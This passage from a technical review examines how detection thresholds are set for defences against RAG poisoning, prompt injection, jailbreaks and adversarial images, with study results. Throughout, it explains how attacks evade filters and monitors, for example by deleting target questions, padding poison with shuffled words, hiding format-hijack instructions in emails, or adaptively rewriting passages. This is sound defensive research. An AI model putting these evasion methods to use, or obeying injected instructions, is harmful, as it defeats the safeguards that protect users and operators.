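With the g-mean objective, knowing the attack raised the g-mean by only 0.004. The monitor made fewer needless rejections but caught 87.9% of wrong predictions, down from 90.9%. With balanced F1 as the objective, the FGSM examples raised the g-mean by 0.057. But a developer with only ordinary images could have had the same improvement by switching to the g-mean objective, since the second and fourth rows of the table are identical.

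The monitor did worst when the developer tuned the threshold on the eight other threats with the g-mean objective. It missed 38.7% of wrong predictions, compared with 12.1% when the developer tuned on FGSM. The monitor missed more because the threshold rose to avoid rejecting some altered images that it scores as unusual but the classifier still labels correctly. With balanced F1, the same mixture lowered the threshold, to catch the errors that some threats cause on images the monitor scores as normal.

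The researchers chose this case because it showed the largest differences between tuning sets among cases that fitted the overall pattern and had an AUROC above 0.8. The overall spread is therefore probably smaller in most comparable cases. However, the advantage could exceed 0.004 in other cases. The paper notes that ordinary images did particularly well as tuning data in this example, probably because FGSM images closely resemble the originals.

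The study has a more basic gap for claims of attack-agnostic robustness, which is that it never tunes on one attack and tests on another. When FGSM was the tested threat, the "other threats" were PGD, DeepFool and six kinds of image not designed to fool a classifier. Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower mixture, such as adversarial attacks only, might work better, but they leave that to future work.

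### When attack labels make no difference

*TopoGuard*, from July 2026, appears to contradict the finding that knowledge of the tested threat helps. It defends RAG systems against documents that are harmless separately but misleading together. For instance, a document about Boeing's facilities in Seattle and another about drug trafficking in Seattle might lead a language model to connect Boeing with drugs. Its detectors link similar sentences into a graph and give a high score when the graph is made up of loosely connected parts.

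The eight settings mentioned earlier pair four such detectors with two collections of questions. In each setting, the detector was calibrated for a 1% false-positive rate, once with attack labels and once without. Using the labels changed the detection rate by at most 0.07 percentage points, well within the sampling error of about 0.4 to 0.5 points.

The results are compatible because the two experiments used different rules to set thresholds. *TopoGuard* fixed the false-positive rate, so attack labels could change almost nothing. Dang and colleagues optimised a balance of two kinds of error, so their threshold depends on the attack scores. In the earlier example with normal curves, maximising the g-mean gives the same thresholds as the Youden index, and these differ from attack to attack.

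The studies also differ in what the defence should let through. For *TopoGuard*, this was the same kind of benign question in both versions. For Dang and colleagues, it included attacked or degraded images that the classifier still labelled correctly. Adding threats to the tuning set therefore changed the scores of both the inputs to accept and the inputs to reject, so even a fixed rate of needless rejections could have produced four different thresholds. Dang and colleagues also tried a rule that accepts 95% of correct predictions. With every tuning set, this rule gave a worse g-mean and F1 than the g-mean objective, but fewer needless rejections. They compared the two rules only within each tuning set, so the results do not show how much the choice of tuning set matters under the 95% rule.

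Fixing the target false-positive rate does not show whether that rate was a sensible choice. At 1% false positives, the *TopoGuard* detectors caught between 27% and 35% of attacks on one collection of questions and between 5% and 7% on the other. The AUROC figures were much more encouraging, at 93–95% and about 80% respectively. A developer who saw such low detection rates might well accept 3% or 5% false positives, but the comparison deliberately excludes using attack labels to choose the target.

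Attack examples also influenced the weighting in one of the four detectors, which combines the graph score with a measure of how few named people, places and organisations the documents share. To choose the weights, the researchers compared nine values on the test attacks and also considered how well the detector resisted attackers who try to evade it. They gave 60% of the weight to the name measure. At that setting the detector caught 32.6% of attacks with 0.44% false positives, while the graph score alone caught 26.6% with 0.43%. This six-point difference is more than 80 times the largest effect of dropping labels from the threshold calibration. The paper's statement that operators need no labelled attacks is correct for the threshold, but the researchers used attacks to choose the weight that operators would inherit.

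### Settings that help against one attack and hurt against another

Lowering a threshold never reduces detection of any attack. Changing settings that shape the score or the model itself, however, may strengthen protection against one attack and weaken it against another.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found such a conflict in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a network's parameters. They trained image classifiers at different learning rates and tested them against transfer and query-based attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses substitute models, ten in these experiments, to build deceptive images that may also fool the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker repeatedly submits images to the target, here with a limit of 500 queries, and uses the target's outputs to improve them. Both attacks could change each pixel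 by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The table gives the share of images the models still classified correctly. The group of three combines networks trained on separate parts of the data by averaging their outputs.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
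| Three networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Three networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| One network, ImageNet | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| One network, ImageNet | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |

For the single CIFAR-10 network, a developer who tuned only on the query-based attack would choose a learning rate of 0.08, and the network would withstand 29% of query-based attacks and practically no transfer attacks. A developer who tuned only on the transfer attack would choose a rate of 0.0002, and the network would withstand 49% of transfer attacks and 15% of query-based ones. Tuning on the wrong attack therefore lowers robustness by about 49 points against transfer attacks and 14 points against query-based ones. The paper's largest gains were both in the group of three networks, where lowering the rate improved accuracy under the transfer attack by up to 64 points and raising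 it improved accuracy under the query-based attack by up to 28.

Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to the model's smoothness, or how gradually its error changes as the image changes. High learning rates tend to produce smoother models. An attacker who searches by querying has to alter an image more to fool a smooth model, and often runs out of queries or exceeds the pixel limit. But the attacker's substitute models are usually smooth too, and deceptive images transfer more easily between similar models. A low learning rate makes the target less like the substitutes, which blocks transferred images but leaves weak spots that querying can find.

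The results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, follow the same pattern, but a low rate looks much less attractive there. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 gained 9 points against the transfer attack but lost 22 points against the query-based attack and 22 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

Tuning on both attacks together removed most of the conflict. The researchers searched 100 combinations of learning rate and three other training settings for ones with high accuracy on unaltered images and a high score on whichever attack did more damage. A single CIFAR-10 network trained with the selected combination withstood 51% of transfer attacks and 30% of query-based ones, with 87% accuracy on unaltered images. Both attack figures are slightly better than the best achieved by changing only the learning rate and leaving the other settings at their defaults. Developers who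 can adjust several settings of a defence may therefore not have to sacrifice robustness to one known attack to stop another. However, the search and the reported results used the same two attacks, so the gain might not extend to a third.

The ordering argument from the previous section doesn't apply here, because it assumes a fixed score. When a setting changes the model, it can also change which attack is hardest. For the single CIFAR-10 network, the hardest attack was the transfer attack at a learning rate of 0.1 and the query-based attack at 0.0001.

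### The same attack at a different strength

An older comparison shows that a threshold can fail even when the type of attack stays the same. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, tested five methods for finding poisoned images in a classifier's training data, including their own, CCA-UD. They set every threshold on benign images, aiming for 5% false positives, and then varied the share of poisoned images in the attacker's target class.

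One of the methods, Activation Clustering, divides the images of each class into two groups according to the network's internal representations. If one group is much smaller, the method treats it as poisoned. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it found over 99% of the poisoned images when they made up 19% or 26% of the class. At 36% it found none, although its AUROC was 0.998. The method had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones almost perfectly, but the poisoned group was too large to count as suspicious. A looser threshold would have caught it but might also have caused false alarms in clean classes, which this AUROC does not include.

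At other poisoning rates, the main problem was the detection score rather than the threshold. Below 10%, the AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.76. At 55% it was close to zero, because the poisoned images outnumbered the benign ones and the method flagged the benign ones instead. Guo, Tondi and Barni concluded that no single threshold worked at every poisoning rate for Activation Clustering or for a second method, Cluster Impurity. Benign calibration worked much better for CCA-UD and another method, Beatrix. On the digits, their false-positive rates in the poisoned class stayed between 3% and 7% at every poisoning rate and for all three attacks.

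The attacker chooses the poisoning rate, so a defence that depends on that rate is not attack-agnostic, even if its threshold comes from benign data. A developer who tested Activation Clustering only at poisoning rates of 19% and 26% would have had no warning of what happens at 36%.

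## Tests of fixed thresholds on new attacks and new benign traffic

Activation Clustering failed because an attacker could raise the poisoning rate while the rule for judging clusters stayed the same. Researchers can look for such failures by fixing a threshold, testing it on attacks or benign traffic not used to choose it, and counting the misses and false positives. Several studies from 2026 did this for RAG poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks.

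The poisoned documents in these RAG attacks are similar enough to an expected question that the system retrieves them, and they contain a false answer that the attacker wants the model to repeat. Prompt injection plants an instruction rather than a false fact.

### From poisoned facts to injected instructions

BiRD, which Gao and colleagues present as free of assumptions about the attack, filters documents before the language model reads them. For each question, it retrieves the 20 most similar documents. It then runs a new search with each of these documents as the query and compares the resulting ranking with the ranking for the original question. Poisoned documents tend to produce similar rankings, because the attacker wrote several of them to match the same question. If sim is a document's similarity to the question, and ρ is the correlation between the two rankings over the documents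 they share, the score is

sim / (1 − ρ).

BiRD removes every document that scores above 2.5. With a similarity of 0.8, for example, it removes the document if ρ is above 0.68.

Gao and colleagues justify their threshold of 2.5 with the scores of poisoned documents from PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, on the MS MARCO question collection. They give no formula for deriving the threshold from those scores. They then apply it to a prompt injection attack on the same collection, having used no injected documents to set it. This is level 3 in the scheme above (tuning on one attack and testing on another). They conclude that the threshold generalises well to an attack it was not tuned on.

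The paper's evidence is a comparison with three other defences. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B, injection succeeded in 22–27% of attempts against BiRD, depending on which retrieval model searched the database, compared with 27–31% for the next-best defence and 50–71% for the other two. This comparison omits the undefended system. In the paper's main results, injection succeeded in 26% of attempts with no defence, so BiRD came first because the other three defences made injection more successful.

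| Retrieval model | Injection success, without → with BiRD | PoisonedRAG success, without → with BiRD | Accuracy when nobody attacks, without → with BiRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 26% → 22% | 86% → 17% | 81% → 59% |
| Contriever | 26% → 27% | 85% → 24% | 81% → 60% |
| DPR | 26% → 25% | 88% → 27% | 78% → 64% |

Gao and colleagues' full results, from 27 combinations of question collection, retrieval model and language model, follow the same pattern. BiRD reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate in all 27, by between 39 and 87 percentage points. The success rate of injection fell in 10 combinations, stayed the same in 5 and rose in 12, and on average it was one point higher with BiRD than without. So BiRD protects well against PoisonedRAG, the attack used to set its threshold, but these results show no protection carrying over to injection.

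A lower threshold might have worked better. The paper gives neither the scores of the injected documents nor the share that BiRD removed, so those scores could be just below 2.5 or similar to those of benign documents. Lowering the threshold would also remove more useful documents. BiRD already reduces accuracy by 14 to 22 points without an attack, so a system that faced only injection would be better off without it.

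Accuracy with BiRD was also higher under the PoisonedRAG attack (68–76%) than with no attack (59–64%) in the three settings in the table. This may be because poisoned documents at the top of the list disturb the rankings and so lower the scores of the benign documents. BiRD would then remove more benign documents in normal use than during an attack, and a developer who tuned it only on poisoned search results would underestimate how many it removes in normal use.

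### Misplaced thresholds and lost signals

A fixed threshold can fail on new inputs in two ways. It may be *misplaced*, so that it no longer lies between the scores of attacks and benign inputs, though the scores are still separate. Or the *signal* may be *lost*, meaning the scores overlap so much that no threshold gives acceptable results. Many failures combine both, as when the developer in the normal-curve example tuned on attack A and then met attack B.

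Researchers can test whether missed attacks are due to a misplaced threshold or an inadequate score. They measure the misses at the deployed threshold, move the threshold until it gives a tolerable false-positive rate on the new benign traffic, and measure again. If most of the misses disappear, the threshold was misplaced. If they remain, the developer needs a different score.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, made this comparison for filters against poisoned documents. They edited the poison without changing its false claim and left the filters unchanged. Their first edit deleted only the target question, which PoisonedRAG's released code puts at the start of every poisoned passage. The question helps the passage rank highly but also gives a filter something easy to detect. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they examined used poison that began with the target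 question. After the deletion, the search still retrieved 93% of the passages.

One of the filters, RAGuard, flags a document if it resembles the question unusually closely, or if a small language model predicts one half of the text much better than the other. It sets its thresholds using benign documents. Deleting the question lowered RAGuard's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised its miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. At a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, it would have missed 79.6%. The threshold was still roughly right, so the additional misses came mainly from RAGuard's scores separating malicious documents from benign ones less well.

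For the second edit, Kumar and Sahaym used medical questions and their own detector, a small neural network that combines features such as a document's length and its overlap with the question. The poisoned documents were much shorter than the benign ones, and the network detected all of them with no false positives. Kumar and Sahaym then took sentences from benign documents, shuffled the words to make them meaningless, and used them to pad the poisoned documents to normal length. The network missed 98.6% of the padded documents, and the share of poisoned documents that reached the language model rose from 0% to 94%.

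| Filter | Poisoned documents | AUROC | Misses at the deployed threshold | Misses at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | General questions, original | 0.953 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard | General questions, question deleted | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Neural network | Medical questions, original | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network | Medical questions, padded with shuffled words | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
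| Neural network | Medical questions, question deleted and text padded | 0.483 | 100% | 95.7% |

An AUROC of 0.953 appears twice in the table, once with 19.1% of the poisoned documents missed and once with 98.6%. The higher miss rate is for the padded documents, where the threshold was badly misplaced. Accepting 5% false positives would have caught about two thirds of the poisoned documents, and the remaining 32.1% of misses reflect a weaker signal. When the researchers made both edits, the network separated poisoned from benign documents no better than chance, and moving the threshold barely helped.

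The threshold was misplaced because the network relied on document length, which had worked perfectly for detecting the original poison. The network had learned to treat short documents as suspicious and normal length as a sign of safety. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without length information, it missed only 2.6% of the padded documents. Training and tuning on poison that happened to be short had therefore affected both the score and the threshold.

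The network's deployed threshold was a cutoff on the estimated probability of poisoning, based on how harmful misses are relative to false positives. The researchers also tried resetting it using benign scores. For poison padded with ordinary prose, this reduced misses from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false positive rate by about 1.5 points. For poison with both edits, it reduced misses by only about 3 points. Benign calibration can correct a misplaced threshold, with more false positives, but it can't help the network distinguish poison from benign inputs when their scores no longer differ.

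Other filters with benign-calibrated thresholds did worse than RAGuard, even on the original PoisonedRAG passages. One, which flags text that a small language model predicts poorly, missed all of the passages and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%. DRS, which looks for unusual shifts in a document's internal representation, missed 85% of them and flagged 15% of benign documents, although its target was 1%. The researchers calibrated DRS on documents retrieved for only 20 questions, which may partly explain the extra false positives. Detection rates varied greatly with how the attacker wrote the documents, even though none of the thresholds used attack data.

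The choice of padding also affects the diagnosis of why a filter fails. RAGuard's misses rose from 0% to 52% when the padding was ordinary medical prose, but it missed nothing when the padding was shuffled words of the same length, so length was not the cause. The fluent prose had made the poisoned documents look normal to the language model inside RAGuard, while the shuffled words made them look stranger. Kumar and Sahaym withdrew their earlier conclusion about length for this kind of filter. The misses with ordinary prose still matter to anyone using RAGuard, because an attacker would have no reason to shuffle the words.

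Testing only one edit on one document collection can also mislead researchers into concluding that a defence is almost unaffected or that it has collapsed. Deleting the question raised the neural network's miss rate by 0.9 points on medical documents and 42.1 points on financial ones. Padding the text raised it by 98.3 points on medical documents and 1.4 points on financial ones.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender withstood the deletion of the question much better. Both filters look for groups of similar documents, and PoisonedRAG normally inserts five similar passages for each question, with or without the question at the start. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of both filters on the same mixture of five poisoned and five clean passages before and after the deletion. The share of poisoned passages removed fell from 99.6% to 98.0% for TrustRAG and from 88.4% to 83.0% for RAGDefender. This is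 better evidence of transfer than BiRD's result on injection, but it covers only one change to one attack, and that change preserved the similarity these filters look for.

The study used only 40 test questions per collection, and the researchers wrote their own versions of most of the filters, so the exact percentages may differ for the original software. The large changes are harder to dismiss, because each comparison kept the filter, questions and collection the same and changed only the poisoned text.

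### Prompt-injection detectors with a frozen threshold

*Confidently Wrong* reports a similar test of three publicly available prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each detector gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that it is an attack. The paper uses benign prompts to set a threshold for each detector at a 1% false-positive rate, then applies it unchanged to other kinds of input.

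The hardest inputs were emails and tables that ended with an added instruction for the model to change the form of its answer, for example by writing it in emoji, translating it or encoding it in Base64. These hijacks override the user's request but contain no harmful wording.

| Detector | Frozen threshold | AUROC on hijacks | Misses at the frozen threshold | False positives at the frozen threshold | Misses after resetting to 1% false positives |
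|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.004 | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.021 | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100% |

Recalibrating on the new benign documents made detection worse for all three detectors. At the frozen thresholds, they caught some hijacks only because they flagged far more than 1% of ordinary emails and tables. ProtectAI-v2 scored so many of these documents so high that restoring the 1% rate required a threshold of about 1.000, which almost no hijack exceeded. Its scores no longer ranked hijacks above benign documents. Its AUROC was below 0.5, so a random benign document was more likely to outscore a random hijack than the reverse.

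Lowering the thresholds slightly would not have helped much either. Across the tests, missed attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, mostly far below thresholds that were already close to zero. *Confidently Wrong* summarises this as severity, the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks, which was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Severity is this high partly because the thresholds are so low. With a threshold of 0.004, every missed attack must have a severity above 0.996, so the average scores are more informative.

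A further experiment suggests that ProtectAI-v2 misses hijack instructions when the text around them is coherent. ProtectAI-v2 gave the same instructions an average score of 0.600 when 600 characters of neutral padding surrounded them, and 0.007 when the surrounding text was a coherent benign document of the same length. Only the first average is above the frozen threshold of 0.028. Attackers normally hide instructions in real documents, so the detector did worse in the condition closer to a real attack.

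When the researcher gave two language models the documents with injected instructions, 41% of the injections worked on one model and 43% on the other. The injections that a detector missed worked about as often as those it caught, with overlapping margins of error in every comparison.

The change of attack doesn't explain all the misses. The three detectors missed 53–84% of ordinary standalone injections, the kind the thresholds were intended for, but only 1–14% of jailbreaks. A threshold with a well-controlled false-positive rate can therefore have a high miss rate even on the attacks it was intended for, and a different type of attack can be easier or harder to detect.

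*Confidently Wrong* also tests a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge of whether a text contains an injection. At a threshold frozen in the same way, it missed 80.5% of the hijacks. But its AUROC was 0.909, and it flagged only 0.1% of the new benign documents, which left room to lower the threshold. The paper calls this a pure calibration failure, meaning the threshold was misplaced.

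That conclusion is probably too strong. If the judge's scores followed normal curves with equal spread, as in the earlier example, an AUROC of 0.909 would correspond to 67% misses at a 1% false-positive rate and 40% at 5%. The real scores may not follow these curves, but the calculation shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that resetting the threshold will fix the problem, as with the jailbreaks in *Beyond AUROC*. The reset threshold would have to be tested on the hijacks to see how many of the judge's misses it would catch.

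All the hijacks come from one benchmark, BIPIA. The researcher left out the categories whose injected instructions were ordinary requests, such as recommending a book. This is reasonable because a detector may be right to give such requests low scores, but it makes the exact miss rates depend on a judgement about what counts as an attack.

### When the benign traffic changes

The emails and tables differed from the benign prompts used to set the frozen thresholds, so the guarantee of a 1% false-positive rate no longer applied. It also didn't apply to a set of harmless prompts containing words common in injections. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of these prompts, and the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 19% and 13%, although all three thresholds had a 1% false-positive rate on the original benign prompts.

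The choice of benign data can also change detection dramatically. *Confidently Wrong* sets a 1% threshold for ProtectAI-v2 on each of four benign collections in turn and tests all four thresholds on the same jailbreaks:

| Benign data used to set the threshold | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary standalone prompts | 13.6% |
| Benign prompts from the jailbreak collection | 14.1% |
| Emails and tables | 58.1% |
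| Harmless prompts with injection-related words | 94.7% |

No attack examples influenced any of these thresholds, so all four are at level 1. Yet the share of jailbreaks they miss varies by a factor of seven. Reporting only that a threshold is "calibrated on benign data at 1%" omits a choice that may matter more than whether the developer saw an attack.

Shire and Kim (2026) examined false positives in more detail in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained several prompt-injection detectors and chose each threshold by maximising F1 on validation data that included attacks. To measure the effect of chance, they trained each detector five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. For a detector based on the language model DeBERTa-v3, the five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904.

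The resulting detectors still performed similarly, because few inputs had scores in the middle of the range. In one run, 63% of a set of difficult benign prompts scored at most 0.1 and 32% scored at least 0.9, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would have changed the decision for only about 5% of them. F1 was almost flat over a wide range of thresholds, so small differences between runs were enough to move its peak. The operating points that Shire and Kim measured stayed close together, so this flat peak did not coincide with large differences elsewhere, unlike the one for attack A in the normal-curve example.

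A change of benign traffic had a much larger effect than a change of seed. At a threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa-v3 detector had the following average false-positive rates:

| Benign prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts similar to the training data | 1.2% |
| Prompts on security-related topics from public collections | 31.4% |
| Prompts the researchers wrote to resemble attacks | 48.1% |
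| Difficult prompts in a new format, such as JSON | 81.1% |

The security-related prompts discuss subjects such as system instructions and prompt design without trying to override anything. Shire and Kim chose them by topic to make the test difficult, so 31.4% is not an estimate for everyday traffic. It might be closer to what a company would see if many of its users were programmers or security researchers.

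They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps to find one that kept F1 on the held-out test data at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the harmless security-related prompts. No threshold met both conditions for any of their three trained designs in any run. For the DeBERTa-v3 detector, the lowest false-positive rate on these prompts with F1 at 0.95 or more was 22.6% on average and 15.0% in the best run. The detector gave many of these prompts scores close to 1, as high as those of real attacks. A detector can therefore lose its signal when benign inputs start to look like attacks, as well as when attacks start to look benign.

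The type of benign text also mattered in less contrived tests. A simple detector based on word frequencies flagged none of the benign medical texts and 25% of the legal ones. A detector based on DistilBERT, a smaller language model, flagged an average of 0.2% and 25%, although the legal figure varied widely between training runs. The DistilBERT detector also recognised only 44% of attacks phrased in the vocabulary of programming, compared with at least 99% in medicine, law and finance. With a single threshold, its errors were mostly false positives in law and mostly misses in programming.

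The researchers tried to reduce false positives by adding difficult benign prompts to the training data. This almost eliminated false positives on the prompts they had written themselves, which resembled the additions, but left most of those on prompts from public collections. As with tuning on a known attack, the improvement was largest on inputs like those used to produce it. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't close the gap, and whether training on prompts from the public collections would close it remains untested.

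Shire and Kim also tested ProtectAI-v2, one of the detectors in *Confidently Wrong*. The two studies give four very different thresholds for the same trained model, depending on the data and the rule used to choose them. The default is 0.5. Setting the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on benign prompts gave 0.028, using benign emails and tables gave about 1.000, and maximising F1 on the PIDS-Bench validation data gave 0.002. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.002 raised the detection rate on the PIDS-Bench test set from 85.8% to 91.3%, but it also raised false positives on the difficult benign prompts from 21.6% to 32.2%.

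### Jailbreaks from a source kept out of tuning

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* tests a monitor on jailbreaks from eleven sources, such as methods that optimise a string of characters, automated searches and human-written prompts. The researchers left out each source in turn, set the threshold on the others and tested whether the monitor detected the missing source when it appeared in a stream of jailbreak prompts. They repeated this with four language models and several random splits of the data, for 330 configurations in all.

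The monitor works on the target model's internal representation of each prompt and measures how far this lies from the typical representation for each known source. It converts the distance from source k into

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts from k at least as far away) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration prompts from k. A small p means that the new prompt is unusual for that source. The monitor averages −log p over the last ten prompts and keeps the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that fits best. If even this average is above the threshold three times in a row, the monitor raises an alarm.

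The two limits on alarms were 1% of validation streams from a single known source and 5% of those that switched between two known sources. In testing, the monitor raised no alarms in the 1,835 streams from a single known source and raised alarms in 0.6% of those that switched between known sources. It detected the new source in 45.8% of the streams where one appeared. A second monitor, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream instead of the last few prompts, detected it in 64.8% and also raised no alarms in the 1,835 single-source streams.

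Control of false alarms transferred well, but detection was uneven. Resampling the held-out sources gave 95% intervals for the average detection rate of 34–63% for the first monitor and 49–79% for the second. With only eleven sources, the average depends heavily on which ones the study included.

Some of the misses came from a cautious statistical correction for small calibration samples. Without it, the second monitor detected 72% of new sources, with eight false alarms in the 1,835 streams (0.4%), still within the 1% limit. Requiring three crossings in a row makes an alarm harder to trigger at any given threshold, but it also removed isolated false alarms, so the researchers could lower the first monitor's threshold without exceeding their limits. In a test with shorter streams, detection rose from 37.6% with a single crossing to 46.6% with three. The researchers had chosen the number three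 using only known sources, so here tuning on known attacks improved detection of new ones.

Other misses reflect a lack of signal. A new method that produces representations like those of an old one gives the monitor little to detect. Across the eleven sources, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the average evidence against the best-fitting known source lay above the threshold. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* also proves that if prompts from a new source produce the same distribution of p-values as those from a known source, no rule based on those values can tell the two apart. The high correlation is unsurprising because the monitor bases its alarms on the same quantity. It also can't be used to forecast protection against future attacks, because calculating the distance requires prompts from the new source.

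A second random split of the data changed the threshold only from 2.386 to 2.374, and the monitor then detected 41.4% of the new sources in the shorter streams. By contrast, the thresholds of the DeBERTa-v3 detector in PIDS-Bench varied enormously, but its performance was similar each time. The stability of a threshold is therefore a poor guide to how well a defence will handle new attacks.

Every prompt in the streams is a jailbreak attempt, so a false alarm means that the monitor flagged a known kind of jailbreak as new. The false-alarm figures therefore do not measure false positives on benign traffic, and a separate guardrail still has to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary requests. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, Prompt-Guard-2 alone blocked 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the first monitor, which sends every prompt after an alarm to stricter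 review, raised this to 37.4%, and adding the second raised it to 40.0%. Both gains assume that the stricter review stops every harmful response, which the replay did not test.

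## Attackers who know the defence

Most of the attacks in those tests took no account of the defence, but an adaptive attacker does and can keep revising an attack until it gets past. Calibrating the threshold on benign data offers little protection against this, because it guarantees only the false positive rate. In the normal-curve example, the threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign inputs. If an attacker finds working attacks that score like benign inputs, the detection rate also falls to 1%, and attacks that score even lower reduce it further. The attacker's main obstacle is that attacks with low scores may no longer work. Whether they do depends on what the score measures, not on how the threshold is calibrated.

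### A filter based on attention

*Through the Stealth Lens* sets the threshold of its Attention-Variance Filter without using attacks, and then attacks the filter. The filter protects RAG systems from poisoned passages by using the language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word of the answer draws on each word of the input.

The filter adds up the answer's attention to each retrieved passage and converts it to a percentage of the total across all passages. If a single poisoned passage among ten has changed the answer, it has probably received far more than 10%. The suspicion score is the variance of the ten percentages. While the score exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the largest percentage and recalculates, up to a maximum number of removals. If nine passages have equal percentages, the score passes 26.2 when the tenth receives about a quarter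 of the attention.

The developers set this threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the scores of clean retrievals, calculated with Llama 2 on a collection of news questions. The false-positive rate under this rule depends on how the scores are distributed. It would be about 16% for a normal distribution and can be as high as half for others. On the same question collection and model, the filter removed a passage from 24% of clean retrievals. Across six pairings of collections and models, the figure ranged from 9% to 36%. The developers accepted these rates because losing one benign passage out of ten seldom changes the answer. Without an attack, accuracy fell by 4–6 percentage points on average.

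With one poisoned passage among ten, the filter blocked most existing attacks. On the news questions with Llama 2, it cut the success rate of a prompt injection attack from 88% to 5%, and PoisonedRAG's from 17% to 7%. It did much worse against CorruptRAG, another method of writing poisoned passages, which still succeeded in 39% of attempts, down from 63%.

For the adaptive attack, the developers rewrote PoisonedRAG passages with two automated jailbreak methods, looking for versions that still produced the wrong answer but attracted less conspicuous attention. Across two models and three question collections, the rewritten passages succeeded against the filter in 22% of attempts on average and 35% in the two worst cases, compared with about 7% for the original passages.

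Each case used only 20 questions, so 35% is seven successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 59%. This figure is also not directly comparable with the 7%, because the developers favoured questions on which existing attacks had fooled the undefended system. On questions where PoisonedRAG had fooled it, the filter had failed to remove the original passage 5% to 30% of the time. Adaptation may therefore explain only part of the increase.

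The attacker also had unusually good access, including the exact question, the nine benign passages and the model's internals. Rewriting a single passage took up to five hours of computation. *Through the Stealth Lens* describes these attacks as an extreme limit rather than a practical threat. The access they assume is extreme, but each search ran for only 100 steps, and a better search with the same access might succeed more often. Setting the threshold without attack data did not make the filter robust to adaptive attacks, and CorruptRAG, which did not adapt to the filter, did at least as well as they did.

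### The assumed number of poisoned passages

The filter has a second setting, ε, which is the share of passages the defender assumes are poisoned. It limits how many passages the filter can remove. With ten passages and ε = 0.1, the filter can remove at most one. In the main experiments the attacker poisoned exactly one passage in ten, so the assumption matched the attack. The threshold is at level 1 in the scheme above because it is set using only benign data, but ε is at level 2 because the defender has to assume the size of the attack to set it.

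*Through the Stealth Lens* uses the same symbol for the assumed and true shares of poisoned passages and reports no test in which they differ, but the algorithm implies some of the effects. If an attacker poisons two passages and the filter can remove only one, at least one poisoned passage reaches the model, whatever the threshold. If the defender sets ε to 0.4 and nobody attacks, the filter may remove up to four benign passages from a retrieval. The reported false-positive rate would not reflect this extra damage, because it counts a retrieval once however many passages the filter removes.

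Setting ε correctly does not solve the problem either, because the score depends on the number of poisoned passages. Suppose that, out of ten passages, the poisoned ones together attract 60% of the attention, split equally among them, and the benign ones split the rest equally. With one poisoned passage, the score is about 278, far above the threshold. With four, the score is about 17 and the filter removes nothing. In the developers' test with four poisoned passages out of ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded in an average of 33% of attempts across the models.

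The developers also varied the threshold from 10 to 40 and found little change in accuracy or attack success, which is reassuring about the choice of 26.2. But when the filter can remove only one passage, the threshold determines only whether it removes that passage, so this test gives little evidence about how the filter would behave with a different ε.

### Adaptive attacks as test data

Researchers on image classifiers faced the same problem years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel to do the most damage. Attacks that got around this interference defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

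One of the nine defences was trained against the wrong attack. It converted pixel values into a coarse code and trained the classifier on images altered by an attack its developers had devised for that code. The classifier labelled 80% of images correctly under that attack, but only 30% under a stronger one built by Athalye and colleagues. That is worse than the 47% for a classifier trained without the code on images altered by PGD.

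They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change, so a final adaptive attack is comparable to test data. By this reasoning, a developer who lowers a threshold in response to an adaptive attack has turned that attack into validation data. Its success rate at the new threshold may still be worth knowing, but it no longer shows what an attacker who knows the new threshold could do.

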